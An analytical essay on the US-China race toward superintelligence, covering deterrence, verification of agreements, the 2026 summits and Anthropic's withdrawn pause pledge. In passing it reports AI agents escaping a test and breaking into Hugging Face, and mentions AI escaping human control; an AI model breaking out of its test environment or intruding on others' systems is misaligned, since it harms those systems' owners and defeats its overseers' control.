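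*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher affiliated with RAND, gives more specific reasons for doubt. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might even encourage countries to rush, because a country that built superintelligence before it was attacked would have escaped the threat.

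Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage in AI. If no state could, rivals would have much less reason to risk a war to stop the leader. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than today's AI-assisted research. On this view, the close competition of recent years is a poor guide to whether one state could dominate, because no country has started a recursion yet.

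That reply helps with one objection but makes another worse. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the scheme depends on there being a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Full autonomy is a natural threshold, but AI already does so much of the work at companies such as Anthropic that outsiders might not notice when people were no longer needed.

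Whether China would want to attack depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* first examines the premise that China expects superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless, with the Communist Party ousted or the country no longer a great power. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, suggests that Beijing might instead be content to come second, stealing what it could from the Americans and putting the technology to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

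Two of Mueller's colleagues, Burdette and Demelash, studied the risk in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set out the conditions that make a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong, more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In the title of another article, Burdette, Mueller and others predict that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

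Some rough arithmetic shows why belief matters so much. Suppose Chinese leaders count domination by America as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 200. Let b be the chance, in their view, that an American project will succeed and leave them at America's mercy. If an attack would stop the project with probability s and cause a nuclear war with probability w, it looks worthwhile when

100·s·b > 200·w, or b > 2w/s

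All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Kind of attack | Chance it works (s) | Chance of nuclear war (w) | Attack looks worthwhile if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles against a few large sites | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Missiles against hundreds of scattered sites | 25% | 20% | Never |
| Covert sabotage | 25% | 5% | 40% |

A state needs much less fear of its rival to be tempted by covert sabotage than by bombing, and this probably holds for most plausible estimates. Sabotage is also harder to deter, since a government can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Threatening to damage Chinese data centres in return might not help either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones.

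In this example, spreading computing over many sites makes missile attacks pointless. That helps keep the peace but undermines MAIM, because a country that nobody can sabotage is free to race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) still recommends resilience. It proposes that the United States harden its AI industry and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This plan requires less of foreign governments than any other plan for avoiding an attack, but it does not address the risk that the United States loses control of its own AI.

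A state with a commanding lead could also be tempted to attack its rivals. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, observes that a state that already had AGI might do so to keep its advantage.

### Why nuclear weapons might still protect the loser

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the system that kept the superpowers from total war. That system depends on each side's ability to destroy the other even after being attacked, known as a second strike. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, thinks the system will survive.

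AI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and no AI, however intelligent, could make up for the missing test data. The defender can also make the strike harder by building decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, and moving its weapons to randomly chosen places. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, America, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

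Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because a country that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

He uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. He says the outcome of a conflict between nuclear powers over vital interests depends more on which side will run the greater risk than on which is stronger, so the side willing to risk more can hold out against a much stronger one.

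If Fearon is right, the case for a commanding lead is much weaker. Aschenbrenner's main example was the Gulf War, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so neither could march on the other's capital, even with a twenty-year lead in military technology. Each country would therefore have less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it, which would make it safer for both to be careful.

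This reassurance has limits. Fearon accepts that the first country to apply AI on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and that improved targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their second strike with costly and sometimes dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues mention the danger that a weaker state might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A nuclear arsenal also gives no protection against an AI that acts for itself, because it has no cities to lose, and Fearon has no considered view on this kind of AI.

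Even if a first strike could never work, it would be dangerous for Beijing to believe it could, so Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, because grand predictions attract investment. Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who briefs governments on AI, since explaining how powerful it may become could make an attack more likely.

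### Whether moving faster would steady relations

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons led to repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Shortening this period would leave governments fewer chances to misjudge each other. Once AGI exists, they could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Rivals could run these simulations on separate systems but follow shared standards, so that their forecasts had a common basis.

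Kreps's argument assumes that the main governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the amount of computing used and similar signs. A state seeking a commanding lead has good reason to hide these things, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. Her argument also requires both sides to be open, and Kreps concedes that a state that opened up while its rival did not could end up at a disadvantage.

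She also wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Cutting a 20-year wait to ten would remove a decade of guesswork. If only a few years are left, speeding up removes much less guesswork and leaves less time for safety work, which can't easily be replaced. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the same Perry World House collection, writes that haste had already reduced the time for testing. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but outside testers were now getting between a few days and a few weeks.

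Kreps, then, defends fast progress that everybody can see. That visibility would help rivals keep up, so the argument supports speed but hardly a commanding lead.

### What an agreement would need

A mutual slowdown has a large advantage over an American one because it can last longer. America's lead, now about seven months, limits how long it can slow down alone, but the lead wouldn't shrink if China slowed down equally. That would allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Both countries would also be safer from the attacks described above.

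For a mutual ban to work, both governments have to fear the outcome of a race more than they hope to win it. Ordinary Americans seem fairly close to that position. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also report the standard objection, from the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, and concluded that America would hand China "an enormous advantage" if it stopped alone. This objection applies to a unilateral ban, not a mutual one.

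The two governments may find it easier to cooperate against a narrower threat. Fearon expects AI to harm security most by helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which threatens both countries equally. America and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while pointing thousands of them at each other. A similar agreement on AI could keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would not slow the race between the two countries.

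### What inspectors could check

Each side must also be able to detect cheating by the other. Some of what they would need to check is physical and hard to hide, but some is only software.

| | What outsiders can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many advanced chips the few large makers produce and sell | Where all the smuggled and rented ones are |
| Data centres | Where the big ones are and how much power they use | What the chips inside are doing |
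| Large training runs | A good deal, if the developer opens its records | Runs on chips that nobody has declared |
| Methods and uses | What companies publish or show to evaluators | Secret improvements in method, copied weights and military use |

Even counting a country's chips is complicated, because some of the chips it uses may be abroad. Brundage cites a report that Chinese companies were getting around American controls by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to train models there.

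Brundage proposes accounting for computing power as a bank accounts for money. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most computing it could have done. The country then has to explain how it used them. Any computing it can't explain is "dark compute", and the aim is to make this too small to matter. Brundage cites a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for doing part of this. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would have to show inspectors records of the training that produced them.

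Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of all of them. If a secret run used 5% of those chips, a sample of 60 would catch it about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing it is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. Sampling would not detect chips the country never declared. Suppose it hid 5% of its computing power, and better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given ability each year. In a little over four years, the hidden chips could do what all its chips can do today. A limit on large training runs would therefore delay new abilities, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller runs to keep it working.

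None of this hardware monitoring is in general use, and Brundage warns that past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, think that limits on AI itself are close to hopeless. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes throughout the economy, and inspections thorough enough to catch a violation would also reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. They would settle for a "cartel" of leading states and companies that agreed to build military AI with distinct hardware or verifiable markers, so that others could at least recognise it.

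People who favour a ban on superintelligence reply that a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That might have been true of an isolated government programme, but it is less convincing now that private companies sell general-purpose models to the public and use the same models, on the same chips, to build their successors. Evaluators embedded in companies, as Amodei proposes, could tell such a project from ordinary AI work. But each government would have to let in evaluators whom the other trusted, and so far neither has offered to.

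### Who would punish a cheat

A rule also needs a penalty for states that break it. Brundage lists several, from milder to harsher, including cutting off supplies of new chips, switching off chips remotely, tariffs, a full trade embargo and, in extreme cases, military action. He also wants rewards for states that comply, such as early access to AI's commercial benefits.

Most chip penalties would work much better against China than against America, because America and its allies control the supply. China is unlikely to install chips that America can switch off. It could withhold rare earths, as it has before. But if America broke an agreement and seemed about to win outright, a trade sanction might come too late, and sabotage might be China's only remedy.

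MAIM and a treaty are therefore less opposed than they seem. *Refining MAIM* notes that when Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium in 2023, he wanted its members to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Brundage sees an important difference between striking preventively and enforcing a rule. Enforcement responds to a clear breach of a standard, while states are tempted to strike preventively partly because no such standard exists. An agreement could supply the clear threshold that critics say MAIM lacks. It would also give both sides a standard to argue over before anyone attacked.

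### The talks of autumn 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit in late September 2026. At the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, the governments announced plans to set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

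The United States and China agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump meant to leave regulation unchanged and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

An incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, Beijing might take this for an attack, and a channel would let Washington explain quickly. It might also help if a training run failed for no obvious reason and one side suspected sabotage. But the channel doesn't require either government to reveal anything it would rather hide or to limit anything it does.

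On 26 September, the day the channel was announced, Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes" and likened warnings about AI to hoaxes. He said he did not want to cooperate with China on AI because America was ahead by a lot. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, reported this refusal alongside the voluntary accord he had just reached with six American companies.

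The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. On 19 November Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to tackle AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same disagreement.

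Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed. Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

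These versions don't strictly contradict each other, since a president can oppose global rules and still want a few joint ones. But none of them mentions inspections, limits on training or a penalty. Even Bessent's version would leave both countries free to build superintelligence as fast as they could.

### Whether a big lead makes a deal easier

Anthropic believes that talks with China are most likely to succeed while America is far ahead. One argument for this view is that a long lead protects the leader against cheating. Suppose both countries agree to halve their speed, but one secretly keeps going at full speed. It gains half a month on the other every month. If America were seven months ahead, China would have to cheat for 14 months to draw level. If the lead were 24 months, it would take four years. If the two were level, whichever cheated would be ahead from the first day. A country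 with a long lead can therefore accept fairly loose inspections.

China has much more reason than America to worry about cheating. If America cheated for 14 months, its seven-month lead would double. China would need strict inspections to prevent this, and even if both sides complied, the agreement would keep China permanently in second place. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

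When the rivals are equally advanced, the terms of an agreement are simpler, because both sides can accept the same limits and run the same risk. But cheating is also more rewarding than when one side is ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes restraint easier for the country that has it but can make restraint harder for the other.

The autumn talks partly fit Anthropic's view. China, which is behind, asked for cooperation on safety. According to Amodei, it had shown little interest when American officials raised the subject in earlier years. American pressure may have helped change that, but a country that is behind also has an interest in slowing the leader down. Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control, and he has not publicly offered to admit inspectors.

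The American side of the talks fits the view much less well. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not cooperating. Another president might reason differently, and Anthropic could say that a seven-month lead is smaller than the advantage it has in mind. But a longer lead would strengthen Trump's argument. Anthropic's plan requires an American government that still wants a deal when a large lead makes one seem unnecessary.

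One compromise would be a shared limit on AI ability, where America would stop and China could catch up but go no further. This would remove China's main objection, which is to being kept permanently behind. It would also eliminate America's lead, so an American government would agree only if it feared the next generation of AI more than it feared China as an equal.

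## How the argument is used to defend capability work, and whether it does

Americans mostly use the argument for a lead in disputes with each other about regulation, chip sales and public money. They share the premise that America must stay ahead of China but draw quite different conclusions from it. One is that a particular government, company or engineer should build more powerful AI, but reaching that conclusion takes several further steps of reasoning, which people seldom spell out.

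### In Washington

The most direct official version of the argument came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission wanted America to lead and concluded directly from this that the government should build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Officials more often use the argument to oppose rules. *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) gives two examples from September 2026. President Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said at a Breitbart News event in Washington that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

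Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that a Chinese lead would certainly be catastrophic. In the first section's illustration, this would raise the risk under the rival from 20% to 100%. A ten-point rise in America's chance of being first would then justify as much as nine points of added risk, instead of one. Someone who agrees with Bessent should therefore accept much more haste than others would, but not an unlimited amount. The view also needs defending, since China could pull a few months ahead without being able to dominate a country with nuclear weapons.

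*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. It cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The administration's actions do not fit its words well. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls the race argument a "self-serving con" and points out that the same administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Hyams, a former head of the jobs website Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, so he isn't neutral. David Sacks, the White House adviser, answered this objection by defining winning as a world that runs on American technology, and said he preferred Chinese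 AI on American chips to a China that builds its own. His position is consistent, but if a Chinese lead would be as terrible as Bessent says, market share is a poor reason to sell China the chips it lacks.

### What companies ask for

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China, and for which policies. An account by one of the four, published in Transformer, follows the story from 2017 through three American administrations. It draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, essays, companies' submissions to the government, contracts, political donations and earlier news reports. The table gives some of the account's examples.

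| Who made the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 | No limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| OpenAI, advising on the 2025 AI Action Plan | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws |
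| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on selling chips to China |

OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal. The company had used the argument for years. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

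Transformer's history is good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted. It is weaker evidence that they influenced governments, because it cannot show what governments would have done otherwise, and examples chosen to illustrate a pattern do not show how common the pattern is. The article also acknowledges that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported two of the research centres that the article describes as shaping the race strategy, so the article does not leave out organisations that share its funder.

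Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they ask for opposite policies on chips. Agreeing that America should lead therefore isn't enough to choose a policy. Each policy also depends on a claim about what makes the lead longer, and that claim deserves most of the scrutiny.

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made the company's claim to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He listed energy, talent and compute as the resources that decide who leads at the frontier, and thought China was meaningfully behind only on compute. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times what America added. Chhabra concluded that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor America could control, and he urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200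 from China. The administration agreed to allow its sale there that month.

His testimony supports restricting China much more than it supports training bigger models in America, though he also wanted the government to bring the best abilities of every American frontier company into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would mean buying from Anthropic. Internet Governance Project (2026) finds Anthropic's position incoherent, because limiting dangerous models would require cooperation with China, and Anthropic wants to deny China chips. The two aims are in tension, but a government can pursue both, as the United States did when it restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it.

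Zuckerberg's essay *The future is for everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, stresses the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The phrase joins two policies that affect risk very differently, since only the first makes Americans hurry.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

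Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which the risk to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

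This is the argument for a national lead with companies in place of countries, and it depends on the same assumptions. By the policy's own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before it had required the company to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials ended only after newer models had come out. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. These are real difficulties, although uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for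 more caution.

The policy replaces the old promise with two conditional ones. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

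Conditional promises can work better than unconditional ones, because they give a rival that wants a company to slow down a reason to slow down too. But these conditions are hard to meet. A close competitor would release Anthropic from the first promise, and one careless company with a comparable model would release it from the second.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute saw Anthropic's policy change as an announcement that the company was "open for business". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was right to admit the change, but that breaking promises still makes later coordination between companies and governments harder. The second criticism seems more serious, because Amodei's plan to slow down depends on companies trusting each other's commitments, and Anthropic had just shown that such commitments can lapse.

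### A resignation and a statement

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). His job was clearly capability work, since he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Giving up that equity is good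 evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that the company cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow down. Since February, though, any delay under that policy had depended largely on competitors.

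On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first", and that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports the nonprofit's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, has dropped its commitment to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

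*AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nobel laureates, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can all distrust Anthropic and still disagree about what it should do instead. The statement's charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is also unfair, because the company had published a long explanation. More importantly, the statement does not mention China, so it does not address the main reason Anthropic gives for staying in the race.

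### Whose lead the work extends

Assume for now that America should lead. A country's lead depends on its best model, so work at any other company may not affect it. Suppose the top American company is one month ahead of the second, two months ahead of the third and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. If the second company gains two months on every competitor, it takes first place, but the national lead grows by only one month. If the third company gains two months instead, it draws level with the leader and the national lead does not change.

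Capability work could make all AI developers hurry, because a leading company that sees a competitor catching up has less reason to spend time on testing. A company that talks about beating China may therefore mostly be getting ahead of other companies in its own country, which would increase the risk without extending that country's lead.

The best reply is that competitors push the leader to go faster, serve as backups if it fails, and produce ideas that spread to the rest of the industry. Chhabra told the senators that the armed forces need several suppliers. This is true, and it is a good argument for someone who wants military superiority. It is much less help to someone who wants time for safety, because a leader that has to speed up to stay ahead of its competitors uses up that time.

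Some of the work also speeds up China, as Elgan and Hyams both stress, because Chinese companies copy it.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead shows the difference between a national lead and a company's lead. If America were two years ahead of China but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a month of each other, no company would be clearly in front, so the promise would require no delay and nobody would be bound to use the national lead for safety.

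### Safer ways to keep a lead

Export controls, better security and safety research might do as much good as capability work while adding less risk. The table uses only invented numbers and extends the first section's illustration, which started from a risk of 14%.

| What America does more of | Its chance of being first | Change in risk whoever is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | None | 14.0% |
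| Capability work | 70% | Up 2 points | 15.0% |
| Export controls | 65% | Up 0.2 points, from provoking China | 13.7% |
| Security at AI companies | 65% | None | 13.5% |
| Safety research that everyone can use | 60% | Down 1 point | 13.0% |

A measure can raise America's odds of leading by half as much as capability work does, or not at all, and still reduce the overall risk by more. But if capability work adds only half a percentage point of risk, the overall risk would be 13.5%, the same as with better security.

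Export controls can probably change the balance of compute between America and China more than any single company's training run. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that America would produce about 6.89 million AI chips in 2026, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, while Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000. If America sold China a million such chips, that would be at least six times what Huawei could make in a year.

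Security limits what capability work can achieve. Anthropic's post cites a RAND report on the security standard that would stop top-priority attacks by the most capable states. The report calls meeting that standard "currently not possible". If a company trains a better model without that protection, China may obtain it too.

A company can fairly answer that it does not control exports, and that the best security requires the government's help. A country can also pursue export controls, security and capability work at once, so controls are no reason to give up capability work. And if America stopped advancing, China would eventually catch up. These replies show that a country needs some capability work to stay ahead indefinitely, but not that it needs more than it is already doing. They are weaker for individuals, because an engineer has one job at a time and could often work on security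 or safety instead of pretraining. A company likewise chooses how to divide its chips between capability and safety research, although some safety research also makes models more useful and so speeds up AI development.

### If somebody else would do it anyway

An engineer may defend her work on AI capabilities by saying that if she left, someone equally good would take her place. Companies make the same argument about each other. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested it was impossible for one company to slow down without regulation.

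Let b be the amount by which some capability work lowers the risk through a longer lead, h the amount by which it raises the risk through haste, and f the share of the work that nobody else would do. The net benefit of doing it is

f(b − h)

In the first section's example, b was 0.01 and h was 0.02. If nobody else would do the work, doing it adds one percentage point to the risk. If others would do nine-tenths of it anyway, f is 0.1 and the work adds only 0.1 points. Being replaceable shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it can reduce the harm that work does on balance but cannot make the work beneficial.

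So the reply works only if the replacement would be worse. Anthropic has some evidence that it would be, since it has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and some of its competitors have failing ones. If Anthropic closed, its chips, staff and customers would probably go to companies that are on average less careful. That could make its capability work worthwhile even if the same work would be harmful at another company. This reasoning does much less to justify an individual pretraining researcher's job, because she has little say over how carefully the company tests or releases what she helps to build.

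The reply is also better supported for American companies than for China. Transformer notes that China's AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its latest five-year plan refers only to exploring development paths for general AI. Chinese companies would certainly continue if America stopped, but it is far from clear that they would build the same systems at the same time.

If competition is all that keeps each company from slowing down, the obvious remedy is a law that binds them all. The companies' claim is therefore a better argument for such a law than for continuing capability work without one.

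### What only a frontier developer can do

Perhaps the best defence of capability work is that only a developer at the frontier can study frontier risks and influence its rivals. New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and researchers cannot study a model without access to it.

There is some evidence of influence. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union now require something similar. Anthropic is judging its own importance, but its example plausibly helped. More recently, staff at leading companies, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to pace automated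 AI development. Their signatures give the letter more weight because they build the systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

However, rivals can also copy a company that weakens its safety commitments, and Anthropic is not the only company to have weakened its promise to pause. People can also have influence by leaving. Axios reports that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, though he can resign from Anthropic only once and an insider can keep arguing for years.

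Researchers need access to a frontier model to study it, but they do not need to have built it. METR has investigated both Anthropic and OpenAI without training any frontier model itself. It needed the companies' permission both times, but a law could give outside researchers a right to access. Somebody still has to build the model, so outside access does not remove the case for a careful developer altogether, but more of it would reduce the amount of safety research that depends on being a developer.

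The defence is also a better argument for keeping up with the frontier than for advancing it. A company could train models about as good as its competitors' best and still study new dangers soon after they appeared. Anthropic does more than that, as the record set by its Claude Fable 5.2 shows. The company could answer that nobody can reliably aim for a close second, and that trying might lose it the customers who pay for its safety research. That is a fair commercial point, but it means that the company's need for customers, rather than for research, determines how far it advances the frontier.

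### Judging one's own case

People who work at AI companies would lose a great deal if they decided the work was wrong. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a stake of one ten-thousandth was worth $150 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The AI Now Institute calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

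People who gain from the argument can still be right. Those who know most about frontier AI mostly work on it, and many of them feared it before they made money from it. Their critics have interests too, since the signatories of the November statement include founders of other AI companies, who would gain if investors and customers trusted Anthropic less. Anthropic has also turned away business. In September 2025, for instance, it barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated.

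People with a stake in the answer can judge the argument more fairly by imagining a competitor making it. An Anthropic employee who would not accept "we must build it because we are the careful ones" from xAI or DeepSeek should ask what evidence makes her own company's case different. They can also decide beforehand what would be a reason to stop, which most of the Manhattan Project's scientists had not done. The safest course is to give the decision to somebody who has no shares in the company, full access to its evidence, and the power to enforce the answer.

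### When the step would hold

Even if America should lead, it follows that a company or person should do more capability work only under certain conditions:

1. The work has to move the national frontier forward, and by more than it moves China's after copying and theft.
2. The added lead has to be worth more than the added haste. In the formula above, b has to be larger than h.
3. If the purpose is safety, something has to make the whole country's frontier companies spend part of the lead on caution. One company's promise is not enough if its neighbours can overtake it.
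4. The same people and chips could not do more good in security, safety research or enforcing export controls.
5. Somebody who does not profit from the work has checked all this and can stop it.

The third condition does not apply to people who mainly want to keep military power or the tools of repression from Beijing, because a lead can serve that purpose without anyone slowing down. The other conditions still apply to them. If alignment proves easy, the second condition also becomes much easier to meet.

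The conditions are easier to meet for narrow work than for general training. For example, a tool that finds software flaws could protect a country without adding much to the race if it went first to the people who can fix those flaws and did not require a more powerful general model. The conditions would also be easier to meet if American inspectors had good evidence that China was close to superintelligence and would not stop, if American companies could keep their models from being stolen, and if a law limited how fast those companies could go once they were safely ahead. An engineer at a company two months behind its American competitors would struggle to meet even the first condition, whatever she believed about China.
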